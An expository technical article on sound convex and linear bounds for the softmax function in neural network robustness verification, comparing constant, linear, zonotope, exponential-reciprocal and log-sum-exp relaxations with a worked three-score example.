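# Convex and Linear Bounds on the Softmax Function

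## What softmax computes and what a sound bound on it must guarantee

Softmax is a function that turns a list of K real numbers into K probabilities. It exponentiates each number, which makes every term positive, and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The inputs are scores (machine-learning papers also call them logits), written x_1, …, x_K, and the k-th output is the probability p_k. Because softmax treats all scores alike, a formula for p_1 covers every output:

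p_1 = e^{x_1} / (e^{x_1} + e^{x_2} + … + e^{x_K})

Dividing top and bottom by e^{x_1} gives a second form of the same function:

p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^{x_2 − x_1} + … + e^{x_K − x_1})

The second form shows that p_1 depends on the scores only through the differences x̃_j = x_j − x_1, so adding the same constant to every score does not change p_1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this form throughout, partly because it is more numerically stable. When K = 2, the form reduces to the logistic sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^{x̃_2}).

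Modern neural networks use softmax in two places. A classifier applies it at the end, to convert one score per class into one probability per class. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also apply it inside the network, in their attention layers. There, each position in a text produces a query vector, and each position it may draw on produces a key vector and a value vector. The scaled dot product of query and key is a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. K is then the number of positions. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) tests a theory of attention bounds on the language model GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks of 12 attention heads, each applying softmax at every position.

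### What a verifier has and what it needs

A neural network verifier is a program that proves a property for every input in a given set. The standard property is robustness, which means that the predicted class of a correctly classified input stays the same under any change of size up to ε. A softmax at the end of the network can be ignored when proving robustness, because the class with the largest score also has the largest probability. Wei and colleagues note that most verification work up to 2023 dealt with properties of the scores and paid little attention to the softmax outputs. A verifier needs bounds on softmax when the softmax is inside the network or when the property concerns the probabilities.

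When the verifier reaches a softmax, an earlier pass has usually supplied an interval for each score, l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j. The score vectors that satisfy these inequalities form a box. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) notes that often the only information left at this point is the box and a list of weights c_1, …, c_K that the later layers attach to the outputs p_1, …, p_K. The task is to bound Σ c_j p_j from below over the box. The box is usually larger than the set of score vectors that real inputs can produce, because the intervals bound each score separately although all the scores depend on the same input.

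A sound lower bound never exceeds the true value anywhere on the box, and a sound upper bound never falls below it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same requirement as containment, meaning that the approximation must include every value the network produces but may also include others. If the verifier proves a property for this larger set, the property holds for the network. If the proof fails, the network may still satisfy the property, because the violation may involve only values that the network never produces. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call such a case a false alarm in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Some methods always decide correctly, but the problem is NP-hard even for simple networks, and these methods have not scaled to transformers of practical size. Most work therefore goes into sound bounds that are quick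 to compute and as tight as possible.

The soundness proofs behind nearly all published numbers hold for exact real arithmetic, but the programs that compute those numbers run in floating point. Rezazadeh and Davoodi acknowledge this and add a separate check in interval arithmetic, which rounds outward at each step.

### The constant bounds

The simplest sound bounds on p_1 are two constants, one lower and one upper, and even these depend on how one writes the function. For example, let K = 3, with x_1 in [0.5, 1.5] and both x_2 and x_3 in [−0.5, 0.5]. At the midpoint of the box, (1, 0, 0), p_1 = e / (e + 2) ≈ 0.576.

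One way to bound the first form is to bound its numerator and denominator separately. The numerator e^{x_1} lies between 1.649 and 4.482 and the denominator between 2.862 and 7.779, so the quotient lies between 1.649 / 7.779 = 0.212 and 4.482 / 2.862 = 1.566. The interval [0.212, 1.566] is sound, but its upper end is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The interval is loose because x_1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The upper end uses x_1 = 1.5 in the numerator and x_1 = 0.5 in the denominator, which no single input can satisfy.

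In the second form x_1 enters only through the differences, and there it always pushes the same way. Raising x_1 lowers every x̃_j, and each lower x̃_j shrinks the denominator and raises p_1. Since p_1 strictly decreases in each difference, its extremes over a box of differences l̃_j ≤ x̃_j ≤ ũ_j lie at opposite corners:

p̲_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≥2} e^{ũ_j}) and p̄_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≥2} e^{l̃_j})

We can always use the box of scores to bound the score differences, with l̃_j = l_j − u_1 and ũ_j = u_j − l_1. In the example, both differences lie in [−2, 0], so the constant bounds are p̲_1 = 1/3 ≈ 0.333 and p̄_1 = 1 / (1 + 2e^{−2}) ≈ 0.787.

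This interval cannot be tightened, because softmax reaches 0.333 at the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and 0.787 at (1.5, −0.5, −0.5). Ataei proves in general that the constant bounds give the exact range of each output over a score box. The same lemma contains a cruder estimate, that each output stays within a factor e^Δ of its midpoint value, where Δ is the widest score interval. With Δ = 1, that gives 0.576/e = 0.212 and 0.576·e = 1.566, the same interval that the first form produced. The two agree because, when all score intervals have the same width, bounding the numerator and denominator separately amounts to applying this cruder estimate.

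Tighter bounds on the differences improve the constants. If x_1 and x_2 both rise with the same input feature, x_2 − x_1 may vary much less than their separate intervals allow, and a verifier can bound the difference directly. If it proves that both differences in the example stay below −0.3, the lower constant rises from 0.333 to 0.403.

| Output | Value at the midpoint | Smallest value on the box | Largest value on the box |
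|---|---|---|---|
| p_1 | 0.576 | 0.333 | 0.787 |
| p_2 and p_3 | 0.212 | 0.090 | 0.422 |

Each row is exact for one output taken alone, but the outputs cannot all reach their largest values at once, because they add up to 1 and the three largest values in the table add up to 1.63. Verifiers can impose this constraint as a linear equation on the outputs. In the example, it lowers the upper bound on p_2 + p_3 from 0.845 to 1 − 0.333 = 0.667, which is the true maximum. Wei and colleagues credit the idea to DeepT, the transformer verifier that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) presented in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*.

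On this box x_1 is never below x_2, so p_1 − p_2 is never negative. The separate intervals only give p_1 − p_2 ≥ 0.333 − 0.422 = −0.089, and the sum-to-one constraint does not improve this bound, because p_3 can take up the remaining 0.244. The central objection to interval arithmetic for softmax in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) is that when one output rises the others must fall, and subtracting two independent intervals ignores that link.

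### Why the lower bound should be convex and the upper bound concave

The second weakness of constant bounds, which matters more in a deep network, is that they discard how p_1 varies with the scores. Suppose a later layer computes z = p_1 − x_1/4 and the verifier has to show that z is positive on the example box. The constants give z ≥ 0.333 − 0.375 = −0.042, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.201. A large x_1 lowers −x_1/4 but also raises p_1, and the constant bound of 0.333 ignores that increase. The problem remains for small perturbations. Ataei points out that for attention, the error of interval bounds and the movement of the output both shrink in proportion to the perturbation radius, so the bounds keep overestimating by a fixed fraction of that movement.

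The remedy is a pair of functions L and U with L(x) ≤ p_1 ≤ U(x). To be useful in an optimisation problem, L should be convex and U concave, so that the region between them is a convex set. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the segment between any two of its points, and concave if its graph never falls below that segment. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. When a solver minimises a linear function over a convex set, every local minimum is also a global one, so the solver's answer can serve as a proof.

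The graph of softmax, the set of pairs (x, p_1) where p_1 equals the softmax value, is a curved surface and not a convex set. Replacing the equality with L(x) ≤ p_1 ≤ U(x) gives a convex set when L is convex and U is concave. If L were not convex, the segment between two allowed points could pass below L and leave the set. The enlarged set contains the original surface, so the minimum over it is never above the true minimum, as soundness requires. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this scheme for general network layers and defines the best pair for a single layer as its greatest convex lower bound and smallest concave upper bound.

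Linear upper and lower bounds are easy to find for a convex function of one variable. On an interval, the chord, which is the straight line between the endpoints of the graph, lies on or above the function, and any tangent line lies on or below it. Take e^t on [−2, 0], the range of the score differences in the example. The chord runs from 0.135 to 1 and equals 0.568 at t = −1. The tangent at t = −1 is 0.368·(t + 2), which equals 0.368 where it touches the curve and 0 at t = −2.

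Ataei gives a closed form for the largest gap between the chord and the exponential, which is 0.205 for this interval. For narrow intervals of width w, the gap is close to w²/8 times the value of the exponential, so halving the interval cuts the error to roughly a quarter. Constant bounds tighten much more slowly as the interval narrows. For a concave function, the chord is the lower bound and the tangent is the upper bound.

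### Why linear bound propagation needs planes

Convex problems of this kind are solvable but slow, and a large network contains many of them. The faster alternative restricts L and U to affine functions, which are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant, with one lower and one upper function for each neuron. An affine function is both convex and concave, so the curvature conditions hold automatically. This approach is faster because substituting one affine function into another gives an affine function, and the formula stays just as simple through any number of layers.

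This method is called linear bound propagation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang et al., 2018) introduced its best-known version, CROWN, for functions of one variable such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. DeepPoly is a close relative, and the software library auto_LiRPA belongs to the same family. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) extended the approach to attention.

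A backward pass starts from the quantity to bound, written as an affine function of the last layer's neurons, and replaces each neuron with its lower or upper affine bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient. To bound 2p_1 − 3p_2 from below, the verifier substitutes the lower bound of p_1 and the upper bound of p_2, since a larger p_2 makes the total smaller. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the same rule with matrices in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, splitting each weight matrix into its positive and negative entries. The pass repeats this layer by layer until the expression depends only on the network's input. If each input coordinate may move by at most ε from its original value, the minimum of that expression is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

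The example shows what one plane is worth. On the whole box,

p_1 ≥ 0.333 + 0.222·(x_1 − 0.5),

because p_1 is smallest when x_2 = x_3 = 0.5, and along that edge the line touches the true curve at x_1 = 0.5 and stays below it up to 1.5. Substituting this into z = p_1 − x_1/4 almost cancels the x_1 terms and leaves z ≥ 0.222 − 0.028·x_1, which is at least 0.181 on the box. The constants gave −0.042 and the truth is 0.201, so a single plane is enough to prove that z is positive.

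Restricting each side to one plane can loosen the bound, since several planes together always fit at least as well. Liu and colleagues work through the case of a product of two bounded variables, where two different planes are both sound upper bounds. Taking the smaller of the two at each point gives a tighter bound than either alone, but that bound has a kink and is no longer affine. Carrying both planes forward doubles the bookkeeping at each such step, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. A curved convex lower bound is still useful because any plane tangent to it lies below it, and therefore below softmax.

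### Why softmax is harder than a one-variable activation

Every softmax output depends on every score, whereas ReLU and tanh each take one number and return one number, so a verifier can choose their bounds from a single interval. The derivative of p_1 with respect to its own score is p_1(1 − p_1), and with respect to any other score x_j it is −p_1·p_j, which is never zero.

p_1 is also neither convex nor concave, so the chord-and-tangent recipe does not apply to it directly. The example box contains a counterexample to each property. With x_2 = x_3 = 0.5, p_1 is 0.333 at x_1 = 0.5 and 0.576 at x_1 = 1.5. The average of these values is 0.455, but p_1 is only 0.452 at the midpoint, so it is not concave. With x_1 = 0.5, p_1 is 0.422 at both (x_2, x_3) = (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), but 0.452 at their midpoint, so it is not convex.

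As a result, tangent planes to softmax itself are not safe to use as bounds. The tangent plane to p_1 at the midpoint of the box lies above p_1 at the corner (1.5, −0.5, −0.5), where the plane is 0.820 and p_1 is 0.787, and below it at the corner (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the plane is 0.332 and p_1 is 0.333. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulty by counting cases. The sigmoid is convex on one side of zero and concave on the other, so verifiers handle three cases separately: input intervals on the convex side, on the concave side, and across both. A function that changes curvature this way in two variables has up to nine cases. Softmax over n scores changes curvature along each score, so extending this approach directly would require up to 3^n cases, or about 3.5 billion for a sentence of 20 words.

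Ataei makes a good case that softmax is not what makes attention hard to verify. If each score changes by at most δ, the absolute changes in the K outputs sum to at most δ for any K. Over a box of scores, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case of any weighted sum of the outputs. The problem becomes NP-hard only when the query and the keys vary together, because each score is then a product of two changing quantities. But this hardness result concerns the exact worst case of a whole attention head. A verifier that propagates planes still needs an affine bound on each output in terms of all the scores, and the tightness of that bound affects every later layer.

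Most methods avoid the case count by writing p_1 as a chain of simpler functions and bounding each one separately. Shi and colleagues used exponentials and a reciprocal, followed by a product of two variables. The exponentials and the reciprocal are convex functions of one variable, so chords bound them from above and tangents from below. The product is neither convex nor concave, and they derived separate bounding planes for it. A loose bound on one function can make the next one much worse. In the second form, the denominator is 1 plus a sum of positive terms, so it is always above 1, but a loose enough lower bound on it can reach zero, and the reciprocal then has no upper bound. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* rejects the exponential-reciprocal chain because this problem made the certificate fail on wide sets of scores.

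## Bounds from exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal

The published bounds based on writing softmax as exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal differ mainly in where they place their tangent lines and in how many of the curves they replace with lines. At the midpoint of the example box, where p_1 is 0.576, these choices lead to upper bounds ranging from 0.665 to 1.125.

### Exponentials, a sum and a product

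Shi and colleagues start from the first form of softmax, e^{x_1} / (e^{x_1} + … + e^{x_K}). They bound each exponential on its interval [l, u] with its chord and a tangent. They prefer the tangent at the midpoint of the interval because it minimizes the area between the tangent and the chord.

The exponentials end up in a denominator, however, and a tangent to e^t can dip below zero at the left end of the interval. The tangent at a point d is the line e^d·(t − d + 1), which is positive at t = l only if d < l + 1. Shi and colleagues therefore touch the curve at

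d = min{(l + u)/2, l + 1 − 0.01}.

Summing the K chords gives an affine upper bound on the denominator, and summing the K tangents gives a positive affine lower bound. The reciprocal is again bounded above by its chord and below by its tangent at the midpoint.

What remains is to multiply the numerator by this reciprocal. Both factors vary with the scores, so the task is to bound a product xy over a rectangle, where x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. The planes are

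l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

Both inequalities follow from factoring. The product minus the lower plane is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is never negative on the rectangle, and the product minus the upper plane is (x − l_x)(y − u_y), which is never positive. Shi and colleagues prove that no other bounding plane leaves a smaller volume between itself and the surface. One other plane on each side leaves the same volume, and they use the two given here.

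Their proof relies on the fact that the gap between xy and any plane is smallest at a corner of the rectangle, so checking four points is enough. A quotient x/y lacks this property because, for a fixed x, it curves as y changes, and the smallest gap can fall partway along an edge. They therefore take the reciprocal first and multiply afterwards.

At the midpoint of the example box, the three tangents give a lower bound of 4.718 on the denominator, which equals its true value, and the three chords give an upper bound of 5.320. Over the whole box, the lines bound the denominator between 2.359 and 7.779. The reciprocal at the midpoint then lies between 0.187 and 0.295, and the numerator between 2.718 and 3.065. Substituting these ranges into the product planes gives 0.380 ≤ p_1 ≤ 1.125. The lower bound is usable, but the upper bound is weaker than the trivial bound p_1 ≤ 1, as is the tied plane's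 upper bound of 1.194.

Much of this looseness arises because the product planes, like the interval [0.212, 1.566] in the previous section, treat the numerator and denominator as independent.

### Removing the product

The second form of softmax, 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≥2} e^{x̃_j}), has a constant numerator, so it needs no multiplication. DeepT, the verifier in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, uses this form. According to the documentation of boundlab, a software library that implements the same decomposition, the remaining operations are subtraction, exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal.

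DeepT represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope instead of using separate upper and lower planes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a list of affine forms with common generators. Each neuron is a centre plus a weighted sum of these generators, which are variables ε_1, ε_2, … that can each take any value from −1 to 1. Because all the neurons share the same generators, the zonotope captures how their values vary together, and weighted sums and differences of neurons are exact. The range of a neuron is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. DeepT extends zonotopes to perturbations bounded in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, for which the generators cannot all vary independently.

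The usual approximation of a curved function y = f(x) is y = λx + μ + β·ε_new, where ε_new is a new generator. This describes a band between two parallel lines of slope λ, and β is half the band's vertical height. A zonotope verifier adds one such generator for each ReLU whose input can change sign. For a softmax over K scores, each of the K outputs needs K − 1 generators for the exponentials and one for the reciprocal, which makes K² in total.

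The scores in the example become x_1 = 1 + 0.5ε_1, x_2 = 0.5ε_2 and x_3 = 0.5ε_3. The differences are then x̃_2 = −1 − 0.5ε_1 + 0.5ε_2 and x̃_3 = −1 − 0.5ε_1 + 0.5ε_3, with the shared ε_1 recording that both fall when x_1 rises. Each difference lies in [−2, 0]. If the lower line is the tangent at −1, which is zero at the left end, the band around e^t runs from 0.368·(t + 2) up to 0.368·t + 1. The denominator then ranges over [1, 3], and on that interval the reciprocal lies between the parallel lines 1.155 − q/3 and 1.333 − q/3. The result is

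p_1 = 0.577 + 0.123ε_1 − 0.061ε_2 − 0.061ε_3 ± 0.177,

where the last term collects the new generators. At the midpoint of the box, where ε_1, ε_2 and ε_3 are zero, this gives 0.400 ≤ p_1 ≤ 0.755. The upper bound has fallen from 1.125 to a number that carries information.

Making the two lines parallel loosens the upper bound. At t = −1, the chord of the exponential is 0.568, but the upper edge of the band is 0.632, because an upper line with the same slope as the tangent cannot fall below the right end of the curve.

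### The sum-to-one constraint in a zonotope

The bounds on some outputs are much looser than those on p_1. For p_2, the differences are x_1 − x_2 in [0, 2] and x_3 − x_2 in [−1, 1], and the denominator ranges from 1 to 11.1. The band around the reciprocal is so tall on that interval that the form for p_2 covers all of [0, 1], although the true range is [0.090, 0.422].

DeepT recovers part of the loss by using the sum-to-one constraint, which Shi and colleagues did not use. In a zonotope, all K outputs are affine forms in the same generators, so the constraint is a single linear equation in those generators. The verifier can discard any combination of generator values that violates this equation, because it corresponds to no real softmax output.

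One way to use the equation is to rewrite an output in terms of the others. In the example, p_2 = 1 − p_1 − p_3, and the right-hand side is a second affine form for p_2. Its maximum is 0.637, compared with 1 for the original form. Subtracting the separate ranges of p_1 and p_3 from 1 would give a looser upper bound of 0.845. The new form is tighter because it keeps the shared generators. The same ε_1 pushes p_1 and p_3 in opposite directions, so they cannot both be at their smallest.

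DeepT certified average perturbation radii 28 times larger than the previous best method, according to the paper that introduced it. That figure is for the whole verifier, which also treats the dot products in attention differently, so it does not isolate the contribution of the softmax bounds.

### One linear pair that combines both

Wei and colleagues' baseline combines two earlier methods. It uses the second form from DeepT, which avoids a product, and it lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes, as Shi and colleagues do. All the formulas below hold for score differences in the box l̃_j ≤ x̃_j ≤ ũ_j.

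The first step bounds the sum SE(x̃) = 1 + Σ_{j≥2} e^{x̃_j}. Write C(x̃) for the upper bound that uses a chord for every exponential and T(x̃) for the lower bound that uses a tangent:

C(x̃) = 1 + Σ_{j≥2} [(ũ_j − x̃_j)·e^{l̃_j} + (x̃_j − l̃_j)·e^{ũ_j}] / (ũ_j − l̃_j)

T(x̃) = 1 + Σ_{j≥2} e^{t_j}·(x̃_j − t_j + 1)

The tangent points are

t_j = min{ log[(e^{ũ_j} − e^{l̃_j}) / (ũ_j − l̃_j)], l̃_j + 1 }.

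The first entry makes the tangent parallel to the chord. This encloses the least area of any parallel pair, so it suits zonotopes. When the slopes may differ, the tangent at the midpoint encloses slightly less area (0.400 instead of 0.410 on [−2, 0]).

The second entry is the cap that keeps the tangent line non-negative. Shi and colleagues impose the same condition with an added margin of 0.01, which is unnecessary in the second form because the constant 1 already keeps the denominator positive.

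The cap matters more as K grows. On [−2, 0] the tangent parallel to the chord touches the curve at −0.839 and falls to −0.070 at the left end. With K = 16 there are 15 such lines, and their sum plus 1 can be as low as −0.047. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* objects to the whole decomposition because of this problem. The cap fixes it, at least for lines, because T(x̃) cannot fall below 1 when every tangent is non-negative, but the resulting bound is looser.

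The second step bounds the reciprocal p_1 = 1/q_1, where q_1 stands for the sum. The chord and tangent need an interval for q_1, and the lines from the first step supply it:

q̲_1 = T(l̃) and q̄_1 = C(ũ) = SE(ũ) = 1/p̲_1.

The upper end is exact because a chord meets its curve at the endpoints. The lower end is usually too low, because a tangent at t_j lies strictly below the curve at l̃_j. On this interval,

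(1/t_q)·(2 − q_1/t_q) ≤ 1/q_1 ≤ 1/q̲_1 + p̲_1 − (p̲_1/q̲_1)·q_1, with t_q = max{ √(q̲_1·q̄_1), q̄_1/2 }.

The tangent at t_q is on the left and the chord is on the right. The square root makes them parallel, and the alternative q̄_1/2 keeps the tangent from going negative at the right end.

The third step puts the pieces together. Both lines for the reciprocal slope downwards, so a lower bound on p_1 requires an upper bound on the sum, and the other way round:

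L^lin(x̃) = (1/t_q)·(2 − C(x̃)/t_q)

U^lin(x̃) = 1/q̲_1 + p̲_1 − (p̲_1/q̲_1)·T(x̃)

Both are affine in the scores, because C and T are affine in the differences. For the example box the calculation runs as follows.

1. The parallel tangent would touch at −0.839, but the cap is −2 + 1 = −1, so t_2 = t_3 = −1.
2. At the midpoint, where both differences are −1, the chords give C = 1 + 2·0.568 = 2.135 and the tangents give T = 1 + 2·0.368 = 1.736.
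3. At the lower corner both tangents are zero, so q̲_1 = 1, and at the upper corner q̄_1 = 3.
4. The tangent point for the reciprocal is t_q = max{√3, 1.5} = 1.732.
5. The lower bound is L^lin = 0.577·(2 − 2.135/1.732) = 0.443.
6. The upper bound is U^lin = 1 + 0.333 − 0.333·1.736 = 0.755.

The lower bound improves on the zonotope's 0.400 because the chord can be steeper than the tangent. The upper bound equals the zonotope's because both combine the same tangent on the exponentials with the same chord on the reciprocal.

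### Keeping the curves

L^lin and U^lin each replace two curves with lines. Wei and colleagues observe that a convex optimisation problem requires only a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. One of the two curves in each bound already has the required curvature, so it can be kept.

For the lower bound, the sum needs an upper bound, and it must still be the chord bound C, because SE itself is convex and an upper bound on the sum has to be concave. The reciprocal can stay as it is. For the upper bound the roles swap. The sum can stay, and the reciprocal needs its chord. This gives the exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds:

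L^ER(x̃) = 1 / C(x̃)

U^ER(x̃) = p̄_1 + p̲_1 − p̄_1·p̲_1·SE(x̃)

L^ER is convex because 1/q is convex for positive q, and substituting an affine function for q preserves convexity. U^ER is concave because SE is a sum of exponentials, which is convex, and multiplying it by a negative factor makes it concave. The score differences are affine in the original scores, so L^ER is also convex and U^ER also concave in those scores.

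The constants in U^ER come from a better interval for q_1. With SE kept as its own lower bound, the smallest value of the sum is SE(l̃) = 1/p̄_1 exactly, and the linear version has to settle for T(l̃). The chord of the reciprocal between 1/p̄_1 and 1/p̲_1 is the formula above. In the example, p̄_1 = 0.787 and p̲_1 = 0.333, so at the midpoint

L^ER = 1/2.135 = 0.468 and U^ER = 0.787 + 0.333 − 0.262·1.736 = 0.665.

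The table compares the bounds at the midpoint and at the two corners of the score box where p_1 is largest and smallest.

| Scores (x_1, x_2, x_3) | L^lin | L^ER | p_1 | U^ER | U^lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.731 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 1.000 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.443 | 0.468 | 0.576 | 0.665 | 0.755 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.509 |

Both ER bounds are exact at the two extreme corners, while neither linear bound is exact at any of the three points. The ER bounds are also at least as tight as the constant bounds everywhere on the box, because C ≤ 1/p̲_1 gives L^ER ≥ p̲_1 and SE ≥ 1/p̄_1 gives U^ER ≤ p̄_1. L^lin can be looser than the constant lower bound, as at the third point, where L^lin is 0.155 and the constant is 0.333.

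The error in L^ER comes from the exponentials, each of which contributes its own chord gap. At the midpoint, the two gaps add 0.400 to a sum whose true value is 1.736. The error in U^ER comes only from the reciprocal, however many scores there are. It is the distance between the curve 1/q and its chord, and its largest value is (√p̄_1 − √p̲_1)². In the example, U^ER is therefore never more than 0.096 above softmax on the box, while U^lin is 0.213 too high at the first corner in the table.

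The price of the curves is that a verifier needs a convex solver to use them directly.

### Why the ER bounds are never looser

Wei and colleagues prove that L^lin ≤ L^ER ≤ p_1 ≤ U^ER ≤ U^lin everywhere on the box. The inner two inequalities mean that L^ER and U^ER are sound bounds on p_1. They hold because C is at least SE, so 1/C is at most p_1, and because the chord of the reciprocal lies above the reciprocal.

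A tangent to a convex function never lies above it, so (1/t_q)·(2 − q/t_q) ≤ 1/q for every positive q. Setting q = C(x̃) gives L^lin ≤ L^ER. The two lower bounds are equal where C(x̃), the chord bound on the sum, equals t_q, which is 1.732 in the example.

For the upper half, rearrange U^ER as

U^ER = p̄_1·(1 − p̲_1·SE(x̃)) + p̲_1.

The bracket is never negative on the box, because SE(x̃) is at most 1/p̲_1. The tangents lie below the exponentials, so q̲_1 = T(l̃) ≤ SE(l̃) = 1/p̄_1, and therefore p̄_1 ≤ 1/q̲_1. Replacing p̄_1 with 1/q̲_1 therefore cannot lower the expression. Replacing SE(x̃) with T(x̃), which is no larger, cannot lower it either, and the result is U^lin.

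The two replacements are the only differences between the bounds. At the midpoint of the example, the tangents touch the exponentials, so T equals SE and the second replacement adds nothing to the gap between 0.665 and 0.755. The whole gap comes from the first replacement, which uses 1 as the smallest possible sum when the true minimum is 1.271.

### How the linear upper bound becomes worse than a constant

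The loose minimum of 1 comes from the cap on the tangent point. The cap applies when the interval for a score difference is wide enough, wherever the interval lies. For an interval of width w, the parallel tangent is non-negative at the left end only if (e^w − 1)/w ≤ e, which means w is below about 1.75. The difference between two scores, each known to within ±δ, has an interval of width 4δ, so the cap applies once δ exceeds about 0.44. The example's δ of 0.5 is slightly above this threshold.

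When the cap applies to every difference, t_j = l̃_j + 1 for all j, and every tangent line is zero at its left end. The lower bound on the sum falls to q̲_1 = 1, as if the other K − 1 exponentials did not exist. U^lin simplifies to

U^lin(x̃) = 1 − p̲_1·Σ_{j≥2} e^{l̃_j + 1}·(x̃_j − l̃_j).

At the lower corner x̃ = l̃ the sum vanishes and U^lin equals 1, a bound that holds for any probability. Away from the corner U^lin decreases, but only at a rate proportional to p̲_1. It becomes better than the constant p̄_1 only where

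Σ_{j≥2} e^{l̃_j + 1}·(x̃_j − l̃_j) ≥ (1 − p̄_1)/p̲_1.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.639, and the left-hand side ranges from 0 at the lower corner to 1.472 at the upper corner. U^lin is therefore tighter than the constant bound over about 62 per cent of the box of differences and looser over the rest.

On wider boxes, U^lin can be looser than the constant bound everywhere. If all the differences have the same width w, the left-hand side is largest at the upper corner, where the condition reduces to p̄_1/p̲_1 ≤ e·w. For scores known to within ±1, w is 4 and e·w is about 10.9, while p̄_1/p̲_1 can approach e^4, or about 55, when p_1 is small. U^lin is then above the constant at every point of the box unless p̄_1 is at least 0.816. In a softmax over many scores, nearly every output has a small probability, so U^lin doesn't improve on the constant for nearly all outputs on such a box.

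Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the bounds on random boxes. When the scores are known to within ±0.2, so that w is 0.8 and the cap is inactive, U^lin improves on the constant. When the scores are known only to within ±1 and p_1 is small, the average error of U^lin is at least ten times that of the constant.

The lower bound does not degrade in this way because it relies on the chords, which give the largest value of the sum exactly. Its interval for the reciprocal is still too wide at the lower end, but that only shifts the tangent point t_q, and a tangent at any point gives a sound bound.

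In an optimisation problem, the verifier can fix this by adding the constraint p_1 ≤ p̄_1 next to p_1 ≤ U^lin, so that the solver uses whichever is tighter at each point. Wei and colleagues do this in their experiments with a convex solver and report that it helps the linear pair considerably. Linear bound propagation allows only one upper function per output, so the verifier has to choose between U^lin and the constant before finding where on the box the worst case lies.

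## Bounds from the log-sum-exp function

The ER bounds reach p_1 through a reciprocal. Wei and colleagues derive a second family of bounds that goes through the logarithm instead. Because p_1 = 1/SE(x̃),

log p_1 = −log SE(x̃) = −LSE(x̃),

where LSE(x) = log(e^{x_1} + … + e^{x_K}) is the log-sum-exp function. Softmax is then a chain of two steps, r = −LSE(x̃) followed by p_1 = e^r. At the midpoint of the example box, where p_1 = 0.576, the best LSE bounds are 0.511 and 0.622, compared with 0.468 and 0.665 for the ER bounds. In 2026 Rezazadeh and Davoodi and Liu and colleagues both still used the LSE bounds as a softmax relaxation to compare their own methods with.

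### Log-sum-exp is convex and softmax is log-concave

The derivative of LSE with respect to x_j is e^{x_j}/SE(x), which is p_j, so softmax is the gradient of LSE. The second derivatives of LSE are therefore the derivatives of softmax, which form a matrix with p_j(1 − p_j) on the diagonal and −p_i·p_j elsewhere. De Leeuw (2008) gives the same matrix for the multinomial logistic loss, which differs from LSE only by a linear term.

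A smooth function is convex if its second derivative is non-negative along every direction v. For LSE that second derivative is

Σ p_j·v_j² − (Σ p_j·v_j)²,

which is the variance of a random number that equals v_j with probability p_j. A variance is never negative, so LSE is convex. The variance is zero only when all the v_j are equal. LSE is a straight line in that direction, since adding c to every score adds exactly c to LSE.

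The differences x̃_j are linear in the scores, so LSE(x̃) is convex in the scores and log p_1 is concave. This makes p_1 log-concave, although it is neither convex nor concave. Its value at the midpoint of any segment is therefore at least the geometric mean of its values at the two ends. For example, on the edge x_2 = x_3 = 0.5, used earlier to show that p_1 is not concave, p_1 is 0.452 at the midpoint, above the geometric mean of its end values, 0.438.

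LSE is also the convex conjugate of negative entropy, which leads to a separate family of bounds.

### The upper bound

The exponential is increasing, so upper and lower bounds on r give upper and lower bounds on p_1, respectively. The reciprocal in the ER bounds reverses the order. An upper bound on p_1 has to be concave. Since −LSE(x̃) is already concave, Wei and colleagues leave it unchanged and replace only the exponential with its chord.

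The chord needs an interval for r. LSE increases in each of its inputs, so r runs from −LSE(ũ) = log p̲_1 to −LSE(l̃) = log p̄_1 over the box of differences. Along the chord the bound rises from p̲_1 to p̄_1 in proportion to r, which gives

U^LSE(x) = w·p̄_1 + (1 − w)·p̲_1, with w = (LSE(ũ) − LSE(x̃)) / (LSE(ũ) − LSE(l̃)).

U^LSE is concave because LSE(x̃) is convex and is multiplied by a negative factor. It is also a weighted average of the two constant bounds, so it never exceeds the constant p̄_1. In the example, LSE is 0.240 at the lower corner of the box of differences, 1.099 at the upper corner and 0.551 at the midpoint. At the midpoint, the weight w is therefore 0.637 and U^LSE = 0.622.

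U^ER has the same form with a different weight. It is affine in SE(x̃), and it equals p̄_1 at the lower corner and p̲_1 at the upper corner. Its weight on p̄_1 is therefore

w_ER = (SE(ũ) − SE(x̃)) / (SE(ũ) − SE(l̃)),

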